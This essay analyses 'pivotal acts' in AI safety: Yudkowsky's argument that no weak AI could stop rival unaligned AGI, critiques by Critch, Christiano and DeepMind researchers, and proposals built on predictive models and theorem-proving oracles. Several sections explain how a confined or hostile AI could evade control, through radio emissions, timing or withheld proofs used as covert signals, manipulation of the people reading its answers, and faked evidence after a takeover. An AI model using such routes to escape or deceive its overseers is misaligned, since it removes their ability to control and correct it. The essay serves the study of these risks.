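# Pivotal acts in AI safety: the search for one bounded task that would prevent an unaligned superintelligence

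## What a pivotal act is and what danger it is meant to avert

In AI safety, a pivotal act is an action that ensures AI development turns out well, or makes that much more likely. Most people who use the term picture the first developers of a very powerful AI giving it one large but limited task, after which nobody else is likely to cause a disaster with their own AI. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley. Most of the debate about it has been between MIRI's researchers and their critics.

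Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far better than any human at nearly all of it. An AI is unaligned if it pursues goals its makers did not intend, in a way that could kill or disempower humanity. Alignment is the problem of building an AI that doesn't. Yudkowsky and his colleagues hold that an unaligned superintelligence would defeat any human attempt to stop it, and that nobody yet knows how to align one. Even if a careful developer keeps its own system weak or under control, others can build an unaligned AGI soon afterwards.

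### The time window

Yudkowsky put rough numbers on this in September 2021, in a written exchange with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful than he was. In Yudkowsky's best case, AGI becomes possible and its builders could scale it to dangerously superhuman levels. For between three months and two years, only a very few actors have it, and they can choose not to scale it that far. After that, too many people have code that would destroy the world if they ran it at full strength, and it is no longer realistic to expect all of them to hold back.

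So if humanity is to survive, somebody has to use the window to stop the later actors from building an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought this would require the AGI itself, because any act people could manage without it could be done today, and he knew of none. The first builders should therefore look for the least dangerous and most easily aligned task that is still big enough to stop the later actors. A smaller task could succeed completely and still leave the world facing the same deadline.

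*AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect catastrophe, predicts that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Suitable chips are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms, so the share of the world's computing power that a group needs for AGI keeps falling. If the strongest actors all hold back, they only postpone the point at which weaker ones can destroy the world, unless progress in both hardware and software stops across the whole Earth. Yudkowsky compares a safe, weak AI to a sponge, which will never hurt anybody but does nothing to stop a rival laboratory that catches up six months later.

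The danger grows quickly with the number of developers. Suppose, for illustration, that each later developer independently has a 10 percent chance of building an unaligned AGI. With five developers, the chance of at least one unaligned AGI is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. With twenty, it is 88 percent. If the developers use the same methods and so tend to succeed or fail together, the total is lower, though never below 10 percent. The leader could also lower the 10 percent, perhaps by a lot, by publishing its safety methods. But the number of developers keeps growing, and one unaligned AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe.

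Yudkowsky did not explain in the exchange how he arrived at "three months to two years", and *AGI Ruin* gives the time before somebody else destroys the world as six months in some places and a year, two years or three in others. These figures are guesses about how quickly a lead erodes. The argument still holds if they are off by a fair amount, since a leader with five years still has a deadline. A window of twenty or thirty years would weaken the argument, because ordinary politics and research can get a lot done in that time.

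The premise about rivals also has support outside MIRI. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes plans for pivotal acts, accepts in *Pivotal act intentions* (2022) that if other AGI projects keep running, one of them will likely build an unsafe AGI that causes human extinction. He would change one word of the premise, so that it refers to the *world*, rather than the leading *group*, letting those projects run. He disagrees with his opponents about who should stop the projects and how.

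### The definition, and why it is "guarded"

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition appears in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, an online reference work with many entries on alignment theory. The entry also describes a pivotal act in more practical terms, as an action that overturns the current gameboard, either by settling a win or by drastically raising the chance of one.

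The billion-year timescale excludes most good things that people achieve. Other people would have achieved them a little later, and after a billion years that head start makes hardly any difference, while it would still matter whether the first superintelligence had killed everyone.

Yudkowsky calls the term "guarded", in effect asking other writers not to stretch it. He is concerned about supporters of a project who, when told that it matters less for the fate of the world than they had supposed, reply that it is still *relevant* through some long chain of effects. In his example, a funder who fears extinction by AI offers grants for "AI safety", and an applicant wants to write a paper he knows he can finish, on self-driving vehicles and unemployment among truckers. The applicant argues that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to one another,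 and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race.

Every link in that chain might hold, but the paper is only one of many small inputs to economic growth, and growth is only one small input to good relations between states. Yudkowsky's phrase for this is a "large pool of goodness". He regards the argument as a bait and switch, because the applicant attracts attention by invoking the end of the world and then spends the money on trucking. He applies the same reasoning to a machine that proves theorems if it only adds to mathematics in general. A pivotal act should make a clear difference compared with what would have happened without it. If an AI produced emulated human researchers when there would otherwise have been none, for example, its importance would be clear without appealing to a general pool of goodness.

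Yudkowsky also thinks fear leads people to stretch the term. Hugely important problems often stay neglected because something deters people from working on them, and alignment researchers fear spending years on the hard parts without knowing whether progress is possible. A loose definition gives them a respectable way to avoid those parts. One could object that the hard parts may be too hard. He answers that even then, the trucking paper would be a good use of the money only if no neglected and tractable work with a larger effect were left. This is a fair answer, but some long chains of effects are real, and people who distrust indirect arguments as a rule will reject a few true ones along with the excuses.

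### How the meaning has moved

The term took years to spread beyond Arbital. In the forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, Raemon (2022) dates the Arbital entry to 2015 but recalls hearing people discuss the term only from 2020. It spread quickly after MIRI released its 2021 conversations, including the exchange with Ngo. Raemon suspects that most people picked up the meaning from context and never read the entry.

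The definition of "pivotal act" changed in November 2021. Before then, "pivotal" covered both good and bad events. An unaligned AI taking over the universe was a pivotal event, and so was anything that prevented it. This made some natural questions nearly useless. For example, how hard a pivotal act is depended on whether destroying the world counted, since destroying it looks far easier than saving it. MIRI's researchers mostly wanted a name for the acts that would save it. On Arbital, "pivotal act" now refers only to those, "existential catastrophe" to their opposites, and "astronomically significant event" to both. Texts from before the change may use the older, wider sense.

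The same line of research can lead to a pivotal act or a catastrophe. Arbital's examples of catastrophes include a brain scan detailed enough to reveal the algorithms of the cortex, which someone soon uses to build an unaligned AI modelled on the brain. Brain scanning is also how one would create emulated researchers, which are on the list of pivotal acts.

Meanwhile, everyday usage of the term diverged. AISafety.info's *What are "pivotal acts"?*, an explainer for newcomers, gives the typical meaning as a unilateral action with powerful AI that is supposed to reduce the risk of extinction, usually by delaying AI progress or limiting what others can build. Critch criticizes a blunter version, in which one AGI team forcibly shuts down all the others. Johannes C. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complains that many people take the phrase to mean a dystopian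 plan to take over the world with an AGI.

The definition on Arbital does not require a pivotal act to involve force or acting alone. It does not mention AI either, and one of the acts Arbital lists is strong enhancement of human intelligence by any means, though AISafety.info reports that Yudkowsky has stressed he meant an act involving powerful AI. The strict sense does require that the act be enough to avert the danger, a condition the loose sense tends to drop. According to AISafety.info, an attack by people on a single AI laboratory might count as a pivotal act in loose usage but would not under Yudkowsky's definition, presumably because the other laboratories would carry on.

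Yudkowsky is partly to blame for the confusion. In *AGI Ruin* he describes a pivotal act as something that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI that destroys the world. This is narrower than Arbital's definition, which includes making researchers much cleverer, even though that would not by itself stop anyone from building such an AGI. His usual example there is destroying everyone's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to indicate how powerful the act would have to be, but readers have understandably mistaken the example for the definition.

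Raemon's own complaint is that people call an action pivotal when all it does is delay AGI by a few years or decades. The temptation is understandable, because ten extra years would give researchers six times as long if they otherwise had two years, and forty-one times as long if they had three months. A commenter under Raemon's post added that a delay can be pivotal if it is paired with some way of turning the extra years into a lasting good outcome. For example, six years of delay is enough if there is a second plan that is certain to work as long as humanity survives for six years after AGI arrives. Without such a plan, the delay has to last as long as researchers turn out to need.

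Other commenters blamed the name. "Pivotal" and "act" are common words, so people assume they understand the phrase. One commenter suggested that a duller name, such as "gigayear benefit", would have been harder to misuse, which is probably right, but it is too late to change the name.

### Which events count

The examples on Arbital are more helpful than the definition. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis (a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers), and making a billion dollars on the stock market are not pivotal acts. These are enormous achievements by ordinary standards, but none would immediately affect any AI project in the world.

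Three of the examples concern enhancing human intelligence. An extremely expensive treatment that adds about five IQ points, and is unreliable in people who are already very smart, is not pivotal. A widely used gene therapy that brings everyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of at least 120 is borderline. Enhancement is pivotal when the smartest enhanced people are significantly, qualitatively smarter than the smartest unenhanced people. Yudkowsky doesn't explain this ordering, but presumably he thinks that progress on alignment depends on the few ablest researchers. Raising billions of people to 120 would transform politics and the economy, but the smartest people would be about as smart as they are now.

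The other borderline case is a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies. Again, we can only guess why it is borderline. Such a government might prevent unaligned AGI for a long time, but only while it lasted and if its inspectors knew what to look for. It would also leave the alignment problem unsolved unless somebody used the time to work on it.

The remaining pivotal acts on the list are jobs for a task AGI, a general AI that its operators use for limited tasks they set. According to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, each task must be one that a bounded amount of effort and resources is enough to complete, unlike a goal that an AI could always fulfil a little further by doing more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such a system a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own initiative. A genie may be easier to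 make safe, partly because it can stop and ask its users what they meant if it notices that an order is ambiguous. Its operators would also want it to be corrigible, that is, to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, so that they have some chance of catching a mistake partway through a task.

Yudkowsky lists three things such a system might do. It could emulate human researchers and run them at speeds closer to an AI's own. It could prevent all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. It could also design or deploy nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), but this counts as a pivotal act only if it gives the operators a direct route to one of the other acts on the list.

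The central question for anyone who wants to build a deliberately limited AI is which task would help prevent an unaligned superintelligence and also be narrow enough that an AI limited to it would be much safer to build. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Google Maps, for example, is safe in this sense. But most of the interesting tasks seem to need general intelligence, and Yudkowsky denies that any task is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to help.

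### The card deck

Arbital also compares AI research to dealing cards from a shuffled deck until the first ace appears. The aces are superintelligences, red for a good outcome and black for a catastrophe. The other cards are lesser AI systems, such as chess programs and voice assistants. Companies may well want to sell voice assistants and have no interest in AGI, but the danger remains because the dealing continues after each assistant.

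Yudkowsky pictures the hoped-for effect of emulated researchers as a change to a deck of 100 cards with ten aces, one red and nine black. The outcome is good if the first ace turned up is red. Each ace is equally likely to come first, so the chance of a good outcome is 10 percent, however many other cards are in the deck. Repainting eight of the black aces red raises that chance to 90 percent, though the researchers could still fail.

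Dealing more slowly delays the first ace but doesn't change which ace it is. With *N* cards and *k* aces, the first ace appears, on average, at position (*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). Here that is 101/11, or a wait of about 9.2 days at one card a day. If every card takes 1 percent longer, the wait grows by a little over two hours. Adding or removing an ordinary card also changes only the date. A joker that permanently ends the dealing is different, because playing it before an ace appears rules out the black aces. It also rules out the red ones, which is why Yudkowsky classes such a card as astronomically significant without calling it good.

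In the metaphor, nobody paints the black aces red while the dealer is dealing, but real alignment research goes on all the time. Suppose it turned two percent of the aces from black to red every year, and the first ace were ten years away. Slowing the deal by 1 percent would then add about five weeks, enough to turn only another fifth of a percentage point of the aces red. A delay of twenty years would add forty points. So the example is right that small delays achieve almost nothing, but it proves little about long ones, whose value depends, as Raemon's commenter saw, on whether anyone is doing alignment research and how fast it progresses.

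Yudkowsky counts raising the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 percent as pivotal, and calls raising it from 50 to 51 "highly desirable, but not pivotal". The definition sets the threshold only with the word "drastically", and different ways of making that precise give different answers. Raising the chance from 10 to 30 percent triples it but leaves catastrophe likely, whereas raising it from 45 to 55 is half as large a gain but makes a good outcome more likely than not. Forty acts that each added one point would raise the chance from 50 to 90 percent just as one large act would, though none of the forty would be pivotal. Some critics think the concept is misleading for this reason.

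Elsewhere, Arbital offers a test without numbers, which is whether the best strategy after the act is drastically different from the best strategy before it. This works well for emulated researchers, who could stop racing and take time to check their work. It helps less with an act that raises the chance from 50 to 65 percent, because two people might agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the act is pivotal. Yudkowsky grants that nobody would need this kind of qualitative sorting if they could put solid numbers on how much each intervention changes the odds. He thinks such numbers are unlikely to be available, and without them a cut-off at, say, 70 percent would be no easier to apply than "drastically".

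## Why a task weak enough to be safe is expected to be too weak to help

Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the common proposal to use AI only for some job that seems harmless almost always fails in one of two ways. The job may require such powerful thinking that the AI doing it isn't passively safe, meaning harmless because it is weak, whatever its goals are. Otherwise, the job is harmless but doesn't stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He has called this the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. An act that escaped it would be a weak pivotal act (he writes "pivotal weak act"), and he claims that there are none.

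One of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 examples of a task too weak to help is having GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI had not yet released, post scientifically literate arguments about everything on Twitter. He grants that this would be cool but says it wouldn't stop anyone from building an unaligned AGI.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky requires any proposal for a limited AI to be relevant as well as safe. Saying that humanity should build only the safe kind doesn't help, because humanity can't coordinate well enough to stick to one kind indefinitely. An AI that only proved theorems, for instance, has no obvious use that would keep other people from building something else.

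### The steps of the argument

A weak pivotal act has to stop everyone else from building an unaligned AGI. It also has to be something that people can't do now but that an AI that is still passively safe could. Yudkowsky doesn't think people can stop the other developers without AI, because those developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the people who would have to stop them.

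He thinks overcoming that resistance requires an AI that can do things its operators couldn't work out themselves. His usual example of the power required is destroying all the world's AI chips, though he says this is a mild overestimate. An AI that could do this could also build nanotechnology, and he thinks the same is true of any AI that could realistically stop half a dozen would-be AGI builders. The operators would therefore be running a system that could kill everyone and relying on its design to prevent that. He compares such a system to a nuclear core, which melts down unless people actively maintain the properties that keep it stable.

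Yudkowsky objects to the idea of training a harmless AI in a harmless setting until it is good enough and only then giving it the real task. This kind of training takes a huge number of attempts whose failure matters little. Developers could not absorb a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology, and other people would notice their attempts to destroy the world's chips long before the thousandth failure. So the AI would have to apply its skills in situations very unlike its training, and its good behaviour would have to carry over as well.

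Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replies in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers are unlikely to build AI this way. He expects them to train AI systems on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine these abilities in large projects that would at first also involve many people. If so, each piece of the work would be close to something the AI had practised. This is a good answer to the point about training, but it doesn't make the whole project passively safe, because a system that can build nanotechnology in many small steps can still build it.

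### Three quantities

Yudkowsky doesn't use symbols, but a reconstruction with three quantities makes it easier to see what his argument depends on. Suppose for the moment that capability is a single number. Let C_h be the most that humans can do unaided, C_s the highest capability at which an AI is still passively safe, and C_p the lowest capability that suffices for a pivotal act. A weak pivotal act exists only if

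C_h < C_p ≤ C_s.

Yudkowsky's claim is that C_p is greater than C_s.

If C_s is no higher than C_h, no weak pivotal act is possible, whatever the value of C_p, because an AI weak enough to be safe can't do anything its operators couldn't do themselves. Yudkowsky comes close to claiming that C_s is no higher than C_h. He writes that anything substantially smarter than people is a threat at any realistic level of capability, and that a much smarter AI could probably escape human control just by producing outputs that people look at.

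C_h depends on how much time people have. They could do far more in fifty years than in the six months before a rival catches up, so an AI no cleverer than its operators, but a hundred times faster, could do things in those six months that they couldn't. Such an AI might not be passively safe, though, since an opponent who thinks a hundred times faster is dangerous even without being cleverer.

The other two quantities can also change. Operators might safely run a more capable AI if they gave it fewer ways to affect the world, which would raise C_s. C_p depends on how many rivals there are and how hard they resist. Both depend on how much risk people will accept, and Yudkowsky would accept a lot. He says he would take an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

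### A failed search

Yudkowsky has no proof that a pivotal act requires a more capable AI than we can safely use. He points out that people have looked for a pivotal act that a weak AI could perform and haven't found one, and he sees no reason why one should exist.

A failed search for a weak pivotal act is strong evidence against one only if the search would probably have found it. Suppose someone is initially 30 percent confident that such an act exists. If the search had a 50 percent chance of finding an existing act, its failure should lower that confidence to about 18 percent. If the chance was 90 percent, confidence should fall to about 4 percent. The lower figure seems hard to justify, because the searchers were a small community and some may have kept their best ideas to themselves, since Yudkowsky says that all known pivotal acts are outside politically acceptable opinion. Similarly,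 Christiano doesn't take MIRI's failure to find a formula for a corrigible agent as much evidence that corrigibility is unworkable, because society has put very little total effort into alignment.

The better argument for Yudkowsky's claim is that rival laboratories would resist. They presumably protect their computers and plans about as well as the leading laboratory protects its own, so an AI that could defeat their defences could probably defeat its operators' defences too. This is a strong reason to doubt that an AI weak enough to be safe could carry out any act against unwilling rivals. It is a weaker objection to an act that the rivals would welcome. For example, if an AI discovered a cheap and reliable way to align AGI, other laboratories might adopt it without being forced to.

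Critch, a prominent opponent of Yudkowsky's strategy, also believes that weak pivotal acts do not exist. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he quotes Yudkowsky's passage making this claim and takes it as a reason to avoid plans in which a single laboratory acts alone.

The alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was more divided. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight of its members mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over. But their biggest disagreements included whether narrow AI is enough, whether there are any weak pivotal acts, and whether a pivotal act requires a dangerous system. Some members accepted that there are no weak acts, but only on a condition, such as that the aim is to prevent any other AGI from ever being built. One dissenting comment was that there may be engineering solutions that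 don't need a highly capable general agent. Another was that people could end the period of danger by cooperating, perhaps with help from narrow AI.

Most of this disagreement is about C_p. If the act has to defeat every unwilling developer, C_p is very high. If most developers would agree to stop and the AI only has to help them coordinate, C_p may be barely above C_h, or even below it. Yudkowsky's argument therefore relies heavily on his pessimism about cooperation. One DeepMind commenter agrees that narrow AI is insufficient, but only on the assumption that the world can't cooperate to avoid AGI.

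The DeepMind researchers also list as open questions whether developers will know how capable their models are and whether capabilities will increase smoothly. Both questions matter even if a weak pivotal act exists, because a developer would have to stop somewhere between C_p and C_s. That is difficult without good measurements, and impossible if one training run jumps from below C_p to above C_s.

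### Capability is not one number

It is hard to place a chess program on a single scale of capability, because it is superhuman but harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate traits, and considers systems with all three the hardest to align or control. A future self-driving car that outperforms every human driver would have high autonomy and intelligence, but the risk of losing control of it would be negligible because it would lack generality.

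*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) likewise allows that narrow AI agents might be safe to operate if their capabilities are limited enough. Developers could also restrict an agent's actions. For example, they could let a drug discovery agent operate only its laboratory equipment. Some risk remains because several narrow systems might collude.

On this picture, each AI has a profile of many abilities. A weak pivotal act exists if at least one profile is safe, is sufficient for a pivotal act, and can't already be matched by people. An AI could be far better than any engineer at one kind of design while knowing almost nothing about people or computer security. The inequality with three numbers can't represent such an AI, which is a gap in the argument as reconstructed.

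But the gap shows only that a weak pivotal act is conceivable. Neither the self-driving car nor a chess program does anything about rival AGI projects. Yudkowsky also denies that developers can separate abilities so neatly. He says nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. If the abilities needed for a pivotal act are that closely linked, a single number is a reasonable approximation after all.

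Developers also don't seem to be heading towards narrow systems. Google DeepMind's research plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), describes a trend towards more general and flexible AI. So even if a suitable narrow system is possible, somebody would probably have to build it deliberately.

### Proposed weak acts

A writer on the forum LessWrong proposed organisms that degrade electronics as a counterexample. A commenter replied that wrecking civilization doesn't count as a weak pivotal act.

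Another LessWrong thread, *Is this a weak pivotal act*, discusses hypothetical nanobots that destroy only evil AGIs. The questioner took "weak" to mean something like politically mild, and suggested that other laboratories might like the nanobots because they could stop worrying about building an evil AGI by accident. The answer was that a weak act has to be safe because the AI is weak. An act that depends on an aligned AGI, and would fail catastrophically with an unaligned one, isn't weak even if other laboratories would welcome it.

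*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of AI systems that only make predictions, suggests several more serious candidates for a pivotal act. One is to have such a model produce safety research. The model might predict what text will appear on certain websites. Its operators would describe a situation and ask what would come next, for example what safety researchers would publish after many more years of work.

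One bounded task is to obtain a warning. Before releasing an AGI, its makers could ask the model what the world will look like afterwards. They could probably trust a prediction of ruin, but not a prediction that everything will look fine, because an AGI that had taken over might fake the evidence. This method would catch only AGIs unable to fake the evidence, and it would help only if the makers asked and then heeded the warning.

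The operators could also have the model compare many arguments and actions to find those most likely to persuade other people to slow down or join forces. They would look only a few days to a week ahead to limit the danger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes this as still quite risky, and it could backfire if the model produced convincing arguments for false claims. Or the operators could earn money by predicting technological developments, then spend it on safety research or on hiring away people who would otherwise make AI more powerful.

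People already raise money and argue for caution, and they haven't removed the danger. To be pivotal, an AI would have to be much better at these things than people are. But operators should be afraid of an AI with superhuman powers of persuasion, so the trade-off between safety and usefulness remains.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a version of this trade-off specific to predictive models. If the operators ask for too little, another actor may cause a catastrophe first. But if they ask for too much, the model may infer that such an impressive text most likely came from a malign superintelligence, and predict what that superintelligence would write. The output could then be as manipulative as text from a real one.

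To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a malign superintelligence producing whatever text the operators ask for. If human researchers would produce a modest result with a probability of 1 in 10, the superintelligence is the source in about 1 percent of the cases where that result appears. If the operators ask the same model instead for a complete solution that human researchers would produce with a probability of 1 in 10,000, that share rises to about 91 percent.

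Even so, some safe requests may be useful. According to the same study, researchers know how to align predictive models only up to the level of what some group of people could ever accomplish without AI. That level may be well above C_h, because people could eventually accomplish far more than they can before the next laboratory catches up. Such a model would be safe because of what its operators ask it to predict, not because it is weak, so Yudkowsky might not count it as passively safe. It would still be useful if people could have done the necessary work themselves with more time.

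### Whether people could check the output

Operators could instead confine a dangerous AI and use its work only after checking it. The AI could then be more capable than C_s, because the operators would be relying on their checks for safety. Yudkowsky regards this as another form of weak pivotal act and believes that it does not exist either, because no output of an AGI is both checkable by people and enough to save the world.

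In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that a pivotal act beyond human ability must use facts about the world that the AI has worked out and people haven't. The AI knows, at least, that a certain series of actions leads to the desired result. The operators can't trace all the effects of those actions from their own knowledge, because otherwise they could have found the plan themselves. Elsewhere in the essay, he imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to people in the thirteenth century. They could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because they don't know the physics it relies on.

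The weak point is the step from "we couldn't have found it" to "we can't check it." Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development, checking is much easier than finding. Someone who could never design a computer chip can run one and see whether it works. A long number may be very hard to factor, but anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them.

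In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth says he thinks he and Christiano differ mainly over how easy it is to check solutions to problems. He guesses that Christiano considers it generally easy. Wentworth traces the intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one to NP, a class of problems in computer science. He objects that NP problems have solutions that are quick to check by definition. Plenty of other problems aren't known to have this property. If someone tells you the best first move in chess, for instance, you still have no quick way to confirm it.

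Christiano's claim is also about relative difficulty, while the operators need checking to be easy enough in absolute terms. Suppose people would need a million researcher-years to find a solution but only a thousand to check it. Five hundred qualified people would still take two years to check it, and a rival laboratory could well catch up before they finished.

Deception makes checking harder still. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem contained an honest mistake, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. An unaligned AI could deliberately look for errors that its checkers would miss. Ordinary research gives little idea of how well people would catch such errors, because most scientists want their results to be right.

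Yudkowsky sets a very high standard when he requires people to understand all the effects of a plan. Nobody knows all the effects of a new medicine or bridge, and people use them anyway. A comment in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* suggests that people who can't directly evaluate the consequences of an output may still be able to evaluate the reasoning behind it. That would help only if the AI's stated reasoning were its real reasoning.

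How well people can check an AI's work probably depends on what it produces. A machine-checked proof is about the easiest case, because a small program can confirm that every step is valid without anyone having to follow the ideas. A long series of actions in the world is the hardest, because its effects depend on how people and nature respond, and here Yudkowsky's claim is quite convincing. Alignment research is in between, because people can test some results by experiment, but not whether a method will still work on an AI much smarter than any they have built.

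Much depends on that middle case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* anticipates that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the intellectual work on AI safety, so it stresses that people must be able to verify the results efficiently. If Yudkowsky is right that people can't check the most important results, they will have to trust the AI that produced those results.

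## A theorem whose proof would prevent an unaligned superintelligence

Operators need to trust an AI least when it works on mathematics. Whether a theorem follows from its axioms doesn't depend on chemistry, politics or what anyone wants, so an AI could look for a proof while knowing nothing about people or the physical world. Without that knowledge, it would be poorly equipped to manipulate people or build anything. A machine check would also reject an invalid proof, whatever the AI was trying to achieve.

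Operators could therefore probably run a much more capable AI safely if it did only mathematics, which means that C_s, in the notation used earlier, would be higher for such a system. If someone also found a theorem whose proof would prevent an unaligned superintelligence, most of the case against weak pivotal acts would fail. So far, people have had more success designing a safe prover on paper than finding such a theorem.

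### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* is a dialogue about how far one would have to restrict an AI to make it safe. Alice keeps proposing restrictions, and Bob keeps finding ways the AI could still be dangerous. The second half exists only as notes, but the argument is complete.

Alice starts with an AI that only answers questions. Bob replies that its safety depends on how well its makers can give it the goal of doing nothing else, which is hard to formalize. An AI that could build nanotechnology might also protect the world from other AIs, at least for a while, and one that only answers questions is much further from doing so. If the operators ask it how to build the more powerful system, they gain no safety from the restriction. Bob wouldn't give up that much usefulness for an AI that was only 0.01 percent safer.

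Alice puts the computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with a single radio link for its answers, so that the AI couldn't physically act on the world even if it turned against its makers. Bob worries that currents in the circuits give off radio waves, which the AI might learn to control. Alice therefore runs it inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. But it could still manipulate the people who read its answers. Alice decides not to tell it that people exist, but Bob thinks it could deduce a lot from its own code. Alice then limits the answers to a few bits, which leaves no room for a persuasive argument. The AI could still send a signal by choosing when to answer, so she fixes the timing too.

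Bob now asks what anybody could do with a few bits. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. That one-bit answer could be extremely valuable, but nobody could check it. Alice hopes the AI would have no reason to lie, because it couldn't coordinate with future AIs. Bob says that it could coordinate with them, and that any answer might steer the world towards a hostile AI.

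In Alice's last design, nobody has to trust the answer. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't. Thermite then destroys the verifier and the proof. The operators learn roughly one bit per theorem and never see anything the AI wrote. Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless.

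If the verifier is sound, an output of 1 means that the theorem is provable, however hostile the AI may be, but a 0 means only that the AI didn't supply a proof, and it may have had one. A hostile AI would therefore keep a little influence, because it could choose which proofs to withhold. If it could prove ten of the theorems on the operators' list, that choice would give it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible messages.

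Alice objects that the AI could find out whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and could advance mathematics further than people would in two hundred years. Bob sees this as another appeal to the large pool of goodness. He adds that if MIRI had always had the box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but MIRI's own would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month. Its researchers are almost never at the point where they know exactly which theorem they need and lack only the proof, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

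Alice then wants to let the AI also suggest theorems, perhaps along with the outline of an AI design. Bob objects that this would give the AI a rich output channel again, and many ways to influence how people build later AIs.

Bob's estimate describes how one small group worked without the box. With it, they would presumably have spent more of their time turning problems into theorems, because that would have been the only step that still took much work. So the box might have gained them more than a month, though they would still have had to work out which theorems to ask about.

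### Getting more than one bit

A commenter on the entry points out that the oracle is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies a given set of constraints. Each answer is a single bit, but the operators can build a complete solution by asking whether there is one that starts with 1, and if so, whether there is one that starts with 11, and so on. A solution a thousand bits long takes about a thousand questions. The operators could therefore find any object that they can specify exactly and check quickly, such as the factors of a large number.

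But the AI might not always do its best. If several solutions satisfied the constraints, it could steer the operators towards one of them by withholding proofs about the others. The operators could prevent this by writing down a 0 only after the AI had proved that no solution continues with a 1, but such proofs can be hopelessly long.

The operators would also have to write the constraints. Nobody knows how to write constraints such that anything satisfying them would prevent an unaligned superintelligence. Nobody has published a prevention plan that is complete except for knowing whether certain theorems are provable.

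### The ABC Conjecture hypothetical

In a 2021 exchange, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether his picture of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. It didn't, and Yudkowsky said that if an AI could perform a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this would immediately take priority over every other line of research. He added that humanity would still be in danger, and that he wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody.

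Yudkowsky's example was the ABC Conjecture, a problem about the prime factors of two numbers and their sum. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof. People could try to build a shallow mind that memorized a huge number of fairly simple proof patterns through self-play. It would never understand mathematics as abstractly as people do, but its wide memory and deep search might be enough to find a proof. Yudkowsky wasn't sure this would work, but he couldn't rule it out.

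*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a 2022 forum post, quotes a further explanation by Yudkowsky from the same debate. Human mathematics is full of goals, because people prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. Yudkowsky thought that a fairly simple outer program, like the one that directs the search in the game-playing system AlphaZero, might direct the proving without being able to reflect on itself. That could make it much easier to build a superhuman prover that wasn't an agent. He wrote that he "would pivot there" if someone gave him a pivotal act that consisted entirely of outputting one proof.

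In this story, the aliens have already solved alignment, and people only have to supply one particular proof to be guaranteed an aligned superintelligence. The theorem is only mildly beyond human reach, which matters because Yudkowsky trusted weak mathematical AIs more than brilliant ones. He thought that one with a village idiot's intelligence probably wouldn't destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level. Ngo was more hopeful about both, and expected that such systems could help people solve alignment. Yudkowsky denied that helping with alignment had much in common with proving the ABC Conjecture without thinking too deeply about it.

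### Money, intelligence gathering and a ban

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* looks for a plan to replace the aliens. Its author had earlier suggested using a question-answering AI to make at least $100 billion, spending the money on an international organization to watch for dangerous AGI research, and then persuading the researchers to stop and other people to support a ban. He or she had called this plan stupid to encourage readers to improve it. The 2022 post argues that an AI that only produces machine-readable proofs might be enough, if it is also strong in computer science.

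The money would come from fields such as finance, materials science, nuclear energy and theoretical chemistry. A proof can help in all of these, but only if people first describe the market or material correctly in formal terms. A commenter objected that these were two plans, one for making a lot of money and one for using it to save the world, and that plenty of clever people were already working on the first. The author agreed, and accepted that a very rich backer could fund the second immediately, without any mathematical AI. AI companies have since attracted enormous sums anyway. Anthropic held the largest stock market flotation in history on 19 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. It seems unlikely that another $100 billion would secure a ban on dangerous AGI research.

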